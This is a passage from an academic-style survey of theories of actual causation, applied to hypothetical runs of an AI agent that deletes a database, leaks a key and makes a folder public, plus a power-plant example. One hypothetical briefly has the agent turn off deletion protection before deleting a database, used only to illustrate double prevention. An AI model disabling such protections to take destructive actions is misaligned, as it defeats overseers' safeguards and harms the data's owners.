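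For the repeated command, which step counts as the cause depends on whether the investigator varies the timing or the content of the commands. If the agent had issued the first command (step 2) ten minutes earlier, the folder would have become public ten minutes earlier, while the timing of the second command (step 5) makes no difference. Varying the content favours step 5, at least on a system that obeys the latest instruction. If step 5 had made the folder private, it would have ended up private, but if step 2 had done so, step 5 would have made it public anyway. Lewis varies the content of the orders to show that the major's order was the cause. Content is the relevant variation here too, because the failure is that the folder is public when the run ends, so the test favours step 5 as the cause.

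In the leak case, the upload determines when the key becomes public, so neither writing step influences the timing. Changing what the agent wrote in either step would change which file exposes a working key, so the two steps have equal influence on that.

### Active routes

Hitchcock's 2001 account looks for dependence along a single route rather than using chains. A *route* is a sequence of variables from the step to the failure, in which each variable appears in the equation for the next. A route is *active* if the failure depends on the step when the investigator holds all the variables on other routes between the two at their actual values. A step is a cause if it has an active route to the failure in an appropriate model.

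In the fine model of the deletion case, step 5 has two routes to the failure. One runs from $D$ through $G$ (gone at 21:00) to $F$, and the other also passes through $J$, the midnight deletion. The first route is active because freezing $J$ at 0 makes the failure depend on step 5, as it does under Halpern's modified definition. Step 2 has only the route through $J$, which leaves nothing to freeze, so step 2 is not a cause.

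This reasoning supposes that the job deletes nothing even though the database is still there. Hitchcock warns that some such suppositions are too far-fetched to take seriously. With a suitable extra variable, the boulder would count as having saved the hiker, but only by supposing that it flew towards the hiker's head from a metre away without ever having fallen. A scheduled job failing is much more ordinary.

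In the leak case, neither writing step has an active route, because the other copy stays published. The upload can also lack an active route if each published copy has its own variable. The upload then has one route through each copy, and testing either route means holding the other copy fixed as public, so the key stays public even without the upload. This result can't be right, because the upload is a plain but-for cause. If the model instead uses a single equation for the leak, the upload's route is direct and active. Hitchcock later remarked that a more adequate version would let one route include several paths, which would solve the problem.

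Hitchcock also offers a weaker test for overdetermination. A route from a step to the failure is *weakly active* if the investigator can set some variables off the route to new values, without this alone changing anything further along the route, and the failure then depends on the step. The investigator may remove the second copy of the key, because the first copy would still be published and the key would still be public. The leak then depends on step 2, so step 2 has a weakly active route. By the same reasoning, so do step 5 and the upload.

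The proviso also excludes step 2 of the deletion case as a cause. The failure depends on the scheduled job only if the investigator supposes that the database was still there at 21:00. But then the job deletes it, which changes $J$, a variable on the route being tested.

*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) identifies causation with counterfactual dependence in suitable simplifications of the model, on the idea that one should ignore the backup process. If one ignores the midnight job, the loss depends on step 5. If one instead ignores the direct deletion, the loss depends on step 2, so which step counts as the cause depends largely on the rules for simplifying.

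### What happens by default

The active-route test gives a doubtful result when a precaution is the only reason for the danger. Suppose an agent backs up a table and then, only because the backup exists, runs a risky migration that wipes the original. The data survive in the backup. With the migration held fixed, the data would have been lost without the backup, so there is an active route from making the backup to the data's survival. But without the backup, the agent would not have run the migration, and the data would not have been in danger.

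Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, discusses a case with this structure, in which a bodyguard's assistant adds an antidote and a friend then adds poison to make the assistant look good. To solve it, he distinguishes the *default* value of a variable, which we expect if nothing intervenes, from its *deviant* values. Usually, inaction is the default and actions are deviant.

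All the variables on paths from one event to another form a network. This network is *self-contained* if each of its variables takes its default value whenever the variables feeding into it from within the network take theirs, with everything outside the network as it actually was. Hitchcock proposes that in a self-contained network, our causal judgements closely follow the but-for test. In other networks, failing the but-for test doesn't rule out causation, and he uses weakly active routes or the Halpern-Pearl definitions instead.

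In the migration case, the migration would not have happened without the backup, and the data would have survived without the migration. The data's survival therefore doesn't depend on the backup, so the backup didn't cause it.

For late preemption, Hitchcock prefers a model without a variable like $J$. He points out that people can judge a poisoning without knowing anything about the bodily processes that the slower poison would have set off. He also raises a problem that applies to the database. The job deletes nothing if the scheduler is broken or if somebody else has already deleted the database. So even if the database existed at 21:00 and the job deleted nothing, the database might not have survived until morning.

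His alternative relies on the fact that some states persist. If the database exists at 21:00, the default is that it still exists at 08:00. If it is gone at 21:00, the default is that it stays gone. Without $J$, the equations are

$$G = D, \qquad F = G \lor S$$

and the default value of $F$ is whatever value $G$ has. Because $G$ is actually 1, $F$ takes its default value of 1 with or without step 2. The network from step 2 to the failure is thus self-contained, the failure doesn't depend on step 2, and step 2 is not a cause. The network from step 5 is different. If $G$ were 0, the job would still make $F$ equal 1, which would now be deviant. The but-for test is therefore not decisive, and the test for weakly active routes counts step 5 as a cause.

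This is probably the most natural treatment of the deletion case in this line of work, because it relies on the ordinary thought that one can't delete what is already gone. It also distinguishes the two copies of the key from the unneeded antidote, even though their equations have the same form. The antidote and each copy fail the but-for test, but failing it rules out only the antidote, because the drinker would have survived by default without it. If one copy of the key had been missing, the other would still have made the key public, which is a deviant outcome.

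The same reasoning favours step 2 as the cause when the command is repeated. Once the folder is public, it stays public by default, so step 5 changes nothing. The influence account favours step 5 on a system that obeys the latest instruction. The first verdict relies on the fact that settings persist, and the second on the fact that a later command can override them.

### Singly or together

Whether each copy of the key caused the leak, or only the two together, depends partly on how we divide events. Lewis at first thought that no dependence-based account could count each overdetermining event as a cause, but Martin Bunzl's work changed his mind. Bunzl had noticed that such events often jointly produce an intermediate event, without redundancy. In the leak case, this could be the upload of two copies. That upload depends on both writing steps, since the agent would have uploaded only one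 copy if it had skipped either step. If the leak depends on the upload, a chain of dependence runs from each writing step to the leak.

The argument assumes that without the two-copy upload there would have been no upload at all, rather than an upload with one copy. Lewis explicitly makes the corresponding assumption about his own example. The argument also needs some limit on which changes make an upload a different upload. If having one copy fewer does, correcting a typo in a third file might too, and the correction would then have caused the leak.

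Schaffer argues more directly that each event is a cause by itself. Besides the points about prediction and explanation, he argues that both rocks completed their paths to the window, whereas a preempted backup's process is typically cut short. This distinction carries over well to software. Each copy of the key went from the agent's edit to a public file, but the midnight job never got as far as deleting anything.

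He also asks anyone who denies that each rock is a cause on its own to explain what each rock does. If it does nothing, it is mysterious how two of them break a window. If it contributes part of the force, and that part would have been enough alone, it is hard to see why it isn't a cause. The answer is even plainer for the leak, since anyone who opened the configuration file could read the whole key.

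Two of his other arguments apply less well to this case. He argues that the effect can be controlled through either throw, because throwing a rock faster would have broken the window sooner. But writing the key sooner would not have leaked it sooner. He also argues that a court would blame each vandal for the window, but here one agent took both steps.

The main opposing argument comes from the philosopher D. H. Mellor, who holds that a cause must make its effect more probable. Given the second copy and the upload, the leak was already certain, so the first copy couldn't make it more likely. Schaffer replies that preempting causes can fail this requirement too. If a weak thrower's throw stops a strong thrower from throwing, it makes the window less likely to break, but may still break it. Step 5 of the deletion case also fails the requirement if the midnight job was certain to work, and a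 requirement that excludes step 5 can't be a good reason for excluding the copies.

### Taking away the knowledge of the failure

In *Actual Causation*, Andreas and Günther (2022) also count each overdetermining event as a cause, but without imagining that it or any other event was absent. They keep the model's equations and remove facts about what happened until what remains doesn't determine whether the effect occurred. Then they add the candidate cause and check whether the effect follows. In their basic definition, the effect must still follow no matter which other actual facts the investigator also forces to hold.

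The equation for the leak is $F = P \land (K_1 \lor K_2)$. In the actual run, the agent wrote both copies and published them, so all four variables are 1. The test of step 2 keeps only the fact that the agent published the files. This fact doesn't settle whether the leak occurs, because the model still allows that neither file contained the key. Adding $K_1 = 1$ makes the leak certain, and it stays certain when any other actual facts, such as $K_2 = 1$, are added. Step 2 is therefore a cause, and step 5 passes likewise. The upload passes if the test starts from the fact that the agent wrote the first copy.

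Testing the first copy requires removing the fact about the second. If $K_2 = 1$ stayed in the model along with the upload, the leak would already follow, leaving nothing for step 2 to bring about.

Forcing actual facts matters more in the deletion case. With all the facts removed, adding the scheduled job makes the failure certain, because at midnight the job either deletes the database or finds it already gone. But the job actually deleted nothing. Once the investigator forces that fact, the failure is no longer certain, so step 2 fails. Step 5 passes, because a direct deletion at 21:00 leads to the failure whatever the job does.

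Andreas and Günther argue that accounts which test for dependence under contingencies are flawed in principle, because the strategy that solves preemption and overdetermination gives wrong results for switches, such as one that sends a train down one of two tracks that later rejoin. They also had to amend their own basic definition to handle some switches, by requiring that a cause make a weak kind of difference.

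### More than one concept of cause

So many definitions may compete because they are not all definitions of the same thing. Fischer (2021), in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, proposes to keep three:

- A *total* cause passes the but-for test.
- A *path-changing* cause passes it when some other variables keep their actual values.
- A *contributing* cause passes it when other variables may also take non-actual values, within limits much like those of Halpern and Pearl's updated definition.

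Every total cause is also path-changing, and every path-changing cause is also contributing, so the table lists each step under the strongest label that applies. It uses the fine model for the deletion case and, for the folder case, a model with one variable per command and "make private" among the agent's options.

| Case | Total | Path-changing | Contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | None | Step 5 | None |
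| Deletion, if the schedule prompted step 5 | Step 2 | Step 5 | None |
| Leak | Step 9 | None | Steps 2 and 5 |
| Leak, if the agent copied the second key from the first file | Steps 2 and 9 | None | Step 5 |
| Repeated command, if the latest command wins | Step 5 | None | Step 2 |

The fourth row has the same structure as an example that Fischer uses against accounts with a single concept. A gang leader and his henchman both shoot someone, and the henchman shoots only because the leader does. Both seem to be causes, but only stopping the leader would have saved the victim. Halpern's modified definition doesn't count the henchman as a cause, and the updated definition treats the two men alike. Separate labels avoid both results.

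Fischer's main argument is that people look for causes partly to learn where to intervene, and the three kinds of cause call for different interventions. Stopping a total cause is enough to prevent the effect. Contributing causes that aren't total or path-changing need separate interventions on several active processes. A path-changing cause that isn't total needs one intervention on the cause and another on whatever would take its place.

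The replacement is easy to miss because it may do nothing visible until someone removes the first cause. It can also do more damage. Suppose the midnight job runs a script that deletes the database and then its backups, but stops with an error if the database is missing. If only step 5 were blocked, the company would lose its backups as well. The label "path-changing" gives the developer a reason to look for a second threat, which a report that step 5 "caused the loss" does not.

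Fischer objects to joint causes because they don't show whether one intervention is needed or several. The objection seems weak for the leak case, where the developer can infer from the joint cause that both copies must be removed. The label "contributing" doesn't show how many interventions are needed. In one of Fischer's own examples, eight of eleven board members vote against a policy, and each of the eight is a contributing cause of its defeat. A supporter would have to win over three of them to get the policy passed.

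## Accounts of which step produced the failure

The claim that step 5 of the deletion case destroyed the database describes what happened at 21:00, without comparing it to a run in which the agent held back. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, the philosopher Ned Hall argues that "cause" has one meaning for descriptions like this and another for such comparisons. One event *depends* on another if it would not have occurred without it, as in the but-for test. One event *produces* another if it helps to bring it about. Step 5 produced the loss, although the failure at 08:00 does not depend on it. Step 2 set up a job that never deleted anything, so it did not produce the loss, and it also fails the but-for test.

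### Dependence and production

Hall starts from five principles that each seem true of causes but can't all be true of a single relation. Three of them fit together: causes of causes are causes, an unbroken series of events in space and time connects a cause to its effect, and the causal structure of a process depends only on the process itself and the laws of nature. The third is the idea behind Lewis's quasi-dependence. The other two principles, that anything an event depends on is a cause of it and that a failure to act can be a cause, conflict with these three.

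The conflict appears when an agent turns off a safety setting. Suppose there is no midnight job, but the server rejects delete commands until the agent turns off deletion protection at step 4. The loss depends on step 4, but step 4 never touched the database, and no unbroken series of events leads from it to the loss. It only removed something that would have stopped step 5, a pattern that Hall calls double prevention. The delete command ran just as it would have on a server that never had protection. Hall concludes that all five principles are true, but that the first three describe production and the other two describe dependence. Step 4 is therefore a cause of the loss in the sense of dependence but not in the sense of production.

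The distinction also helps with two earlier examples, the April rain that delayed a forest fire and the agent that postponed a deletion. Hall points out that the rain is part of the reason there was still a forest to burn in June. So the rain is arguably a cause of the June fire, though it did not produce it. Similarly, the postponement is part of the reason there was still a database to delete at midnight.

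Hall does not allow absences as causes or effects in production. On his account, step 5 produced the destruction of the database at 21:00, but not its absence at 08:00. Production therefore explains what destroyed the database more directly than it explains why the staff couldn't use it in the morning.

Some philosophers deny that there are two concepts of causation. *Antipluralism PSA Draft* (2021), a reply to Hall, argues that causation is production alone and that dependence is not a causal concept. Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, proposes that there is one causal reality and two levels of talk about it. An investigator doesn't need to settle this, because a report can state both that step 5 destroyed the database and that stopping step 5 alone would not have saved it. The more practical difficulty is that Hall is much less confident in his analysis of production than in the distinction,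 and picking out the producing step in a log takes a more exact rule.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed one such rule to replace the but-for test in injury law. His *NESS test* counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of conditions that actually obtained and were together enough for the outcome. As Sarmiento and colleagues explain, Wright wanted this part of a legal inquiry to be purely factual. Separate stages address whether the conduct was wrongful and whether other causes reduce the defendant's liability.

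"Necessary" has a weaker meaning here than in the but-for test. The condition only has to be necessary for that particular set to be sufficient, even if another set would have produced the failure anyway.

*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers 2020) expresses the NESS test in structural equations. $C$ is a *direct* cause of $E$ if $C$ and some set $W$ of actual facts together guarantee $E$ through the equation for $E$, but $W$ alone does not. $C$ is a NESS cause of $E$ if a chain of direct causes leads from $C$ to $E$.

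The fine model of the deletion case has $G = D$, $J = S \land \lnot G$ and $F = G \lor J$. The direct deletion in step 5 guarantees that the database is gone at 21:00, which in turn guarantees the failure, so step 5 is connected to the failure by a chain. A chain from step 2 would have to go through $J$, the midnight job's deletion. But the job deleted nothing in the actual run, and no set of facts needs $J = 0$ to guarantee the failure. Step 2 is therefore not a cause. The coarse model, $F = S \lor D$, counts both steps as causes, since each is sufficient by itself.

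In the leak case, the upload and the first copy of the key are together sufficient for the leak, but neither is sufficient alone. The same is true of the upload and the second copy. All three steps are therefore causes, and each copy counts as an individual cause, as Schaffer argues it should.

Beckers proves that every but-for cause is also a NESS cause. So if the agent deleted the database only because it saw the scheduled job, step 2 is a cause through its effect on step 5, and step 5 is still a cause too.

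The plain test can also count too many things as causes. Suppose the agent had held back at step 5 and the midnight job had deleted the database. The job could delete the database only because it still existed, which it did because the agent held back. Each link passes the test, so holding back would be a cause of the loss. Beckers rejects the corresponding result for Suzy and Billy, in which Suzy's not throwing causes the bottle to shatter.

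An earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens avoids this by also requiring a cause to make a difference, so that a NESS cause counts only if some alternative to it would not have been a NESS cause of the same effect. This requirement excludes holding back, because the direct deletion would also have caused the loss. Unfortunately, it also excludes the direct deletion in the actual run, because holding back would have caused the loss through the midnight job.

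Beckers's *counterfactual NESS* definition, or CNESS, therefore compares paths. The actual step must lead to the effect along some path, and an alternative must not lead there along that path or a shorter one that uses only variables from it. The direct deletion counts as a cause because it reaches the failure through $G$ alone, whereas holding back would reach it through $G$ and $J$. If the agent had held back, that step would not have been a cause, because the direct deletion would have reached the failure through $G$, which is part of the longer path.

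This repair has a drawback in the earlier case of an agent that runs a risky migration only because it has made a backup. Under the definition by Beckers and Vennekens, the backup did not cause the data's survival, because the absence of a backup would also have led to survival, by preventing the migration. Under CNESS, the backup is a cause, because the two routes to survival differ. But the CNESS verdict on the choice between two equivalent deletion tools, like the Halpern-Pearl verdicts, changes if each tool has its own variable, so moving from dependence to sufficiency does not remove the need to choose variables carefully.

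### Which guarantee matters

*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers 2021) distinguishes three ways a setting can be sufficient for the failure. It is *weakly* sufficient if the failure follows whenever the setting is imposed and the equations determine everything else. It is *directly* sufficient if the failure follows whatever values all the other variables take. It is *strongly* sufficient if a chain leads from the setting to the failure in which each step is directly sufficient for the next.

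The deletion case shows why weak sufficiency is not enough for causation. Scheduling the job (step 2) guarantees that the database is gone at 08:00, and without the schedule there is no such guarantee, so step 2 would count as a cause. Beckers rejects a definition based on weak sufficiency because it likewise counts Billy's preempted throw as a cause. Strong sufficiency gives the right answer, since step 5 guarantees the loss at 21:00 and the loss guarantees the failure. Step 2 has no such chain because whether the job deletes anything depends on what has already happened to the database.

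Beckers combines several kinds of sufficiency with two readings of "necessary" to get twelve definitions of causation. One of them is equivalent to Halpern's modified definition. Beckers prefers another, on which a cause belongs to a strongly sufficient set and, if the cause had taken some other value, the set would not have been strongly sufficient along the same network of variables or any part of it.

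The two definitions give different results if the agent copies the key at step 5 from the file it wrote at step 2. Halpern's modified definition counts the first copy and the upload as causes, but not the second copy. Beckers's preferred definition counts all three, because the second copy and the upload were still sufficient for the leak, whatever led the agent to make that copy. This better identifies what exposed the key, though it doesn't show that preventing the first copy would have been enough to prevent the leak.

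The accounts also disagree about some unused scripts. Suppose the agent writes a deletion script, decides not to run it, and for that reason deletes the database with a direct command. Halpern's modified definition counts writing the script and deciding not to run it as a joint cause, because the database would have survived if the script had not existed and the agent had "run" it instead of using the command. Beckers objects to an equivalent result about a loaded gun that nobody fires. Beckers's preferred definition gives the right answer for someone reading the log, which is that the script is a cause only if the agent ran it, however the script and the command are related.

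### The action that changed the state for good

Another group of definitions works directly with a sequence of actions. They use the *situation calculus*, a logical language in which every change results from a named action. Each action has preconditions, which determine when it is possible, and effects, which are the changes it makes. Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski defined causes in this language in 2018, and Shakil Khan and Yves Lespérance revised the definition in 2021. *On the Semantics of Actual Causality in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2025) states the revised version in full.

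Let $s_0$ be the initial state and $s_i$ the state just after the $i$th action, $a_i$. The *primary cause* of an effect $\varphi$ is the action $a_i$ for which

$$\lnot\varphi(s_{i-1}) \quad \text{and} \quad \varphi(s_j) \text{ for every } j \geq i$$

In other words, the effect was false just before the action, true just after it, and true in every later state of the run. Earlier causes come from a second question: what made that action possible and effective? The definition treats the condition

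$$\varphi' = \text{Poss}(a_i) \land \text{After}(a_i, \varphi)$$

as a new effect and looks for its primary cause among the earlier actions. $\text{Poss}(a_i)$ means that the action is possible, and $\text{After}(a_i, \varphi)$ means that the original effect would hold right after it. The search then repeats, and stops when it reaches a condition that already held at the start. As *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* (2019) notes in its account of the original definition, the resulting chain of causes is finite because the run is finite.

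*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) illustrates the search with a power plant whose cooling system fails, is repaired and fails again. The second failure is the primary cause of the system being out of order at the end. The repair is an indirect cause, because a system that is already out of order can't fail again. The first failure is also an indirect cause, because without it there would have been nothing to repair. Calling the repair a cause of the breakdown sounds odd, and a developer should not assume that every cause in such a chain is a mistake.

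In the deletion case, the sequence has to include the midnight job as an action of the scheduler. The database exists until step 5 and is permanently gone right after it, so step 5 is the primary cause. If the agent could have deleted the database from the start, the condition for step 5 already held in the initial state, so the chain goes back no further than step 5 and doesn't include step 2. If the agent first had to turn off deletion protection at step 4, step 4 would be an indirect cause. The definition therefore includes a case of double prevention, which Hall would count as dependence and not as production.

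This use of order differs from simply choosing the later step. If step 2 had scheduled the job for 20:00, the job would be the primary cause, and step 2 would be an indirect cause because it made the job possible.

In the case of the repeated command, the folder becomes public at step 2 and stays public, so step 2 is the primary cause and step 5 has no role. This holds even on a system that rewrites the setting with each command, because the effect to be explained is only that the folder is public. If the agent had made the folder private between the two commands, step 5 would be the primary cause instead.

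These definitions trace what the commands did but have no natural place for the agent's reasons for choosing them. Suppose again that the agent deleted the database only because it saw the scheduled job. The schedule made the deletion likely, but the agent could have issued the command without it, so step 2 is not in the chain. One could add the schedule to the preconditions of the delete command, but that would misdescribe the server. Karimian and colleagues mention related work on what agents know and want, which seems a better way to account for the agent's reasons.

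### Why one copy of the key drops out

In the leak case, the key becomes public at step 9, so publishing is the primary cause. The next condition is that publishing is possible and would expose the key. Assuming the agent could publish from the start, this comes down to whether at least one file contains the key:

| State | First file has the key | Second file has the key | Publishing would expose it |
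|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 2 | no | no | no |
| After step 2 | yes | no | yes |
| After step 5 | yes | yes | yes |

The condition becomes true at step 2 and stays true until the upload. Step 2 is therefore an indirect cause, and step 5 is excluded as a cause because the condition already held.

None of the accounts discussed so far ranks the three steps this way. The answer is right about when publishing became dangerous but wrong about which copies exposed the key, since both went public in the same upload. If the agent had written the two files in the opposite order, the verdict would have switched, although the leak would have been the same. None of the philosophical views of overdetermination allows choosing one copy this way.

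The choice follows from the form of the definition. Khan and colleagues prove that an effect has at most one primary cause in a linear sequence of actions, so each stage of the backward search finds at most one step, and two steps can never share a role.

The problem gets worse if the agent removes the key from the first file at step 7. The first copy of the key then never leaves the agent's machine, and the upload exposes only the second, so step 5 is a but-for cause of the leak and step 2 is not. But at least one file still contains the key at every moment after step 2. The condition therefore still becomes true at step 2 and stays true, so the definition still picks out step 2 and omits step 5.

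Karimian and colleagues offer a method that can handle overdetermination, although they designed it for several agents who act at once. In their example, Suzy has small stones and needs two hits to break a bottle, while Billy has a large stone and needs one. Suzy throws once, and later they both throw at the same moment. By then, either throw is enough to break the bottle. The method finds each smallest set of simultaneous moves that would have been enough and traces a separate chain for each, rather than looking for a single cause. One chain contains Suzy picking up the stones and throwing twice, and the other contains Billy picking up his stone and throwing once.

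Uploading two files can likewise be treated as two simultaneous moves. One chain then leads from step 2 through the publication of the first file to the failure, and the other from step 5 through the publication of the second. If the agent removed the key from the first file at step 7, only the second chain remains. This treatment gives the correct answer with or without the removal.

*A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (Liu and Belle, 2025) proposes a simpler definition that needs no backward search. It looks for the shortest opening stretch of the run after which the effect holds permanently and without which the remaining actions would not have brought it about. In the deletion case, that stretch is everything up to step 5. Removing it removes both deletions, since the job can't run if nobody scheduled it. But the stretch also contains every harmless step before step 5, and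 in the leak case it is everything up to the upload, so the definition isn't much use for ranking steps.

Part of their method is still useful for frozen replays. After removing some actions, they go through the rest in order and skip any that have become impossible. In their example, a robot that never picks up a block can't drop it, so removing the pickup also removes the drop. By the same rule, an investigator can skip a recorded command that refers to a file that no longer exists.

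### Two faults in a power plant

All the effects so far happen immediately when a command runs. But a rising temperature can pass a limit at a moment when no action occurs. Khan and colleagues extend the definition to such effects, again using the example of a power plant.

The core starts at −50 degrees. A pipe ruptures at 5 seconds, and the cooling system fails at 15 seconds. The temperature rises by 35 degrees per second with the rupture alone, by 55 with the cooling failure alone, and by 100 with both. Someone measures the radiation at 20 seconds and repairs the pipe at 26. The effect is that the core has reached at least 1,000 degrees when the pipe is repaired.

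By 15 seconds, the rupture has raised the temperature to

$$-50 + 10 \times 35 = 300$$

The remaining 700 degrees take 7 seconds at the combined rate, so the core reaches the threshold at 22 seconds. The radiation reading is the last action before this, but it has no effect on the temperature. The definition therefore first identifies the interval between actions in which the effect came to hold, here from 20 to 26 seconds, and then the action that brought about the conditions driving the temperature during that interval. Those conditions were the two faults together, and they were first present together when the cooling failed, so the cooling failure is the primary cause.

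| Faults | Core reaches 1,000 degrees | Temperature at 26 s | Temperature at 40 s, without a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 22 s | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| Rupture only | 35 s | 685 | 1,175 |
| Cooling failure only | about 34 s | 555 | 1,325 |
| Neither | never | −50 | −50 |

At 26 seconds, neither the cooling failure nor the rupture is redundant. Both are but-for causes, because the temperature would have been 685 degrees without the cooling failure and 555 without the rupture. The definition singles out one of them, although the but-for test gives no reason to prefer it.

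The published scenario doesn't include a redundant version, but one is easy to construct by replacing the repair at 26 seconds with another radiation reading at 40 seconds and judging the effect then. In this version, either fault alone would have taken the core past 1,000 degrees, and with neither the core would have stayed at −50, so neither fault is a but-for cause. The cooling failure is still the primary cause, for the same reason as before.

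As in the deletion case, the result of the but-for test depends on the deadline. With a deadline of up to about 34 seconds, the failure requires both faults, so both pass. With a deadline between about 34 and 35 seconds, the cooling failure alone would have been enough but the rupture alone would not, so only the cooling failure passes. With a deadline of 35 seconds or later, neither passes. An agent can create the same pattern by starting two processes that fill the same disk, with free space in place of temperature.

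### Removing the backups as well

Khan and colleagues use a modified but-for test to connect their definition with dependence. They replace the primary cause with an action that does nothing, then look for a primary cause in the altered run. If there is one, it must have been a backup to the first, so they replace it too, and repeat this until no primary cause is left. They call the result a *defused* situation. They prove that, if none of the conditions that drive the effect held at the start, then in a defused situation either the effect has disappeared or the run can no longer be carried out.

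In the published scenario, replacing one action is enough to keep the core from reaching 1,000 degrees, but in the redundant version both the cooling failure and the rupture must be replaced. If only the cooling failure is replaced, the core still reaches 1,000 degrees at 35 seconds, and the rupture becomes the primary cause. If both are replaced, the core stays at −50 degrees.

The same procedure also works well for the deletion case. Without step 5, the midnight job becomes the primary cause, and if the deletion by that job is also removed, the database survives. Searching backward from the job then leads to step 2, which scheduled it. For the repeated command, removing step 2 makes step 5 the primary cause, and removing both leaves the folder private. An investigator can find a backup this way without testing every pair of steps.

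In the leak case, however, the test does not reveal that either copy of the key was enough to expose it. The upload is the primary cause, and removing it prevents the leak, so the investigator has no reason to examine the copies. To find the redundancy, the investigator has to apply the test to the earlier condition, that publishing would expose the key. Removing the first copy makes the second the primary cause of that condition, and removing both makes the upload harmless.

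Khan and colleagues say that passing the test does not prove their definition correct. If someone defined the cause as the last action in the run that does anything, the effect would still disappear eventually. In the redundant version of the power plant, that definition would first pick out the reading at 40 seconds, then the reading at 20, and only then the cooling failure and the rupture. Any definition that keeps picking out actions until the effect is gone passes the test, so the test is better evidence of which backups existed than of which step was the cause.

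### Whether the rupture was preempted

Khan and colleagues call any action that the modified test exposes in this way a preempted contributor, meaning that it would have caused the effect if the actual cause had been absent. They note that when change is continuous, such an action can come before the actual cause. The rupture in the redundant version fits this description. But "preempted" suggests an action like the midnight job, which contributed nothing to the loss, whereas the rupture contributed a good deal.

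The rupture alone caused the first 350 of the 1,050 degrees between the start and the threshold. After the cooling system failed, the rupture kept the temperature rising at 100 degrees per second instead of 55. Without the rupture, the core would have reached the threshold about 12 seconds later. Khan and colleagues themselves say that the rupture contributed to the change, though it isn't the primary cause.

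Neither process was finished when the core reached the threshold at 22 seconds. The rupture alone would have needed until 35 seconds, and the cooling failure alone until about 34. At 22 seconds, the core would have been at 545 degrees with only the rupture and at 335 with only the cooling failure. The rupture's unfinished process therefore doesn't show that the rupture was preempted, since the same reasoning would make the cooling failure a preempted cause too and leave no preempting cause.

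Sarmiento and colleagues quote a distinction from Wright that fits the case better. When another factor would have been enough to cause an injury, its effects may have been preempted, or they may have combined with or duplicated those of the act in question. The midnight job's effects were preempted, and the two copies of the key duplicated each other. The rupture and the cooling failure combined. Since each was enough by 40 seconds and neither stopped the other from working, this is a case of overdetermination.

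Which action counts as "primary" also depends on order here, but in the opposite way from the leak. If the cooling system had failed at 5 seconds and the pipe had ruptured at 15, the core would have reached the threshold at 20 seconds. The rupture would then have been the primary cause, although it heats the core more slowly than the cooling failure does. Under the definition, the primary cause in both cases is the action that completed a condition. This is the later action when the condition requires both, as the combined heating rate does, and the earlier one when either is enough, as with the two copies of the key. If a developer reads "primary cause: cooling failure" and repairs only the cooling system, the core will still be above 1,000 degrees at 40 seconds.

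## Scoring steps by degree

The definitions so far classify each step as a cause or a non-cause. In the leak case, the upload and both copies of the key count as causes under many of these definitions, although stopping the upload would have prevented the leak and removing only one copy would not. A numerical score can show this difference, but some well-known scores give a preempted step the same value as the step that preempted it.

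### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, compare two elections with 11 voters. Under the original Halpern-Pearl definition, everyone who voted for the winner is a cause of the victory, whether the vote was 6–5 or 11–0. But in the close election any one of the six could have changed the result, while in the other five more voters would have had to switch sides first. They therefore define the *degree of responsibility* of a cause as

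$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of variables that must change from their actual values to reach a permitted contingency in which the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that isn't a cause scores 0. Each of the winner's voters scores 1 in the 6–5 election and 1/6 in the 11–0 election.

In the leak case, the upload scores 1 because the leak depends on it without any other change. Writing each copy of the key scores 1/2 because the leak depends on it only after one change, the removal of the other copy. If the leak had needed both copies, each would have scored 1, so the scores show whether fixing one file is enough, which the original definition's list of causes does not. Halpern (2014) notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that the scores also distinguish a forest fire that needed both lightning and a dropped match from one that needed only one of them.

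In the fine model of the deletion case, step 2 is not a cause and scores 0. Step 5 is a cause under the contingency that $J$, the midnight job's deletion, stays at 0. Its score depends on whether holding $J$ at 0 counts as a change. Chockler and Halpern's formal definition counts only variables whose values in the contingency differ from their values in the actual run. $J$ was 0 in the actual run, so $k$ is 0 and step 5 scores 1, even though $J$ would have become 1 without step 5.

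The paper's text is less consistent than its definition. Suzy, whose rock breaks the bottle before Billy's can, scores 1/2 in the introduction and 1 in the worked example. The paper also states that a cause scores less than 1 unless the outcome depends on it directly, but Suzy scores 1 in the worked example even though the bottle's breaking doesn't depend directly on her throw.

The difference depends on which contingencies are reasonable. Chockler and Halpern observe that one might not allow a contingency in which Billy throws accurately and still misses. The investigator then has to suppose that Billy didn't throw, which is one change, and Suzy scores 1/2. Likewise, step 5 scores 1/2 under Halpern and Hitchcock's normality requirement if a failure of the midnight job would have been abnormal.

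For planning a repair, 1/2 is probably the better score. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance, with a score of 1 for a component whose failure alone would change the outcome. If step 5 scored 1, a developer who read the score that way would expect blocking step 5 to save the database, but the second deletion would still destroy it at midnight. The choice also affects how steps rank within a run. If misreading a label at step 1 led to both deletions, the misreading is a but-for cause and scores 1. It ranks above step 5 if step 5 scores 1/2, and ties with it otherwise.

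Chockler and Halpern define an agent's *degree of blame* as the expected degree of responsibility over the situations that the agent considered possible before acting. Suppose Suzy thinks four situations equally likely: the bottle is already broken, the two rocks will hit together, hers will hit first, or Billy won't throw. Her degrees of responsibility in these situations are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her degree of blame is their average, 5/8.

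An investigator could average over their own uncertainty in the same way, but the result would not be a degree of blame in this sense. For instance, an investigator unsure of the scheduler's time zone might think there is a 20% chance that the job ran before step 5. If the preempting step scores 1 and the preempted step scores 0, the expected scores are 0.8 for step 5 and 0.2 for step 2.

### Shapley values

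Lloyd Shapley proposed another kind of score in 1953, as a way to share out what the players in a cooperative game achieve together. To apply it to a run, treat the steps as players. Let $v(A)$ be 1 if the failure occurs when the agent takes only the steps in the set $A$, and 0 if it doesn't. As in a frozen replay, the steps in $A$ stay as recorded. Now add the steps one at a time in a random order. The *Shapley value* of a step is the average amount by which adding it raises $v$. For step $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ steps, this is

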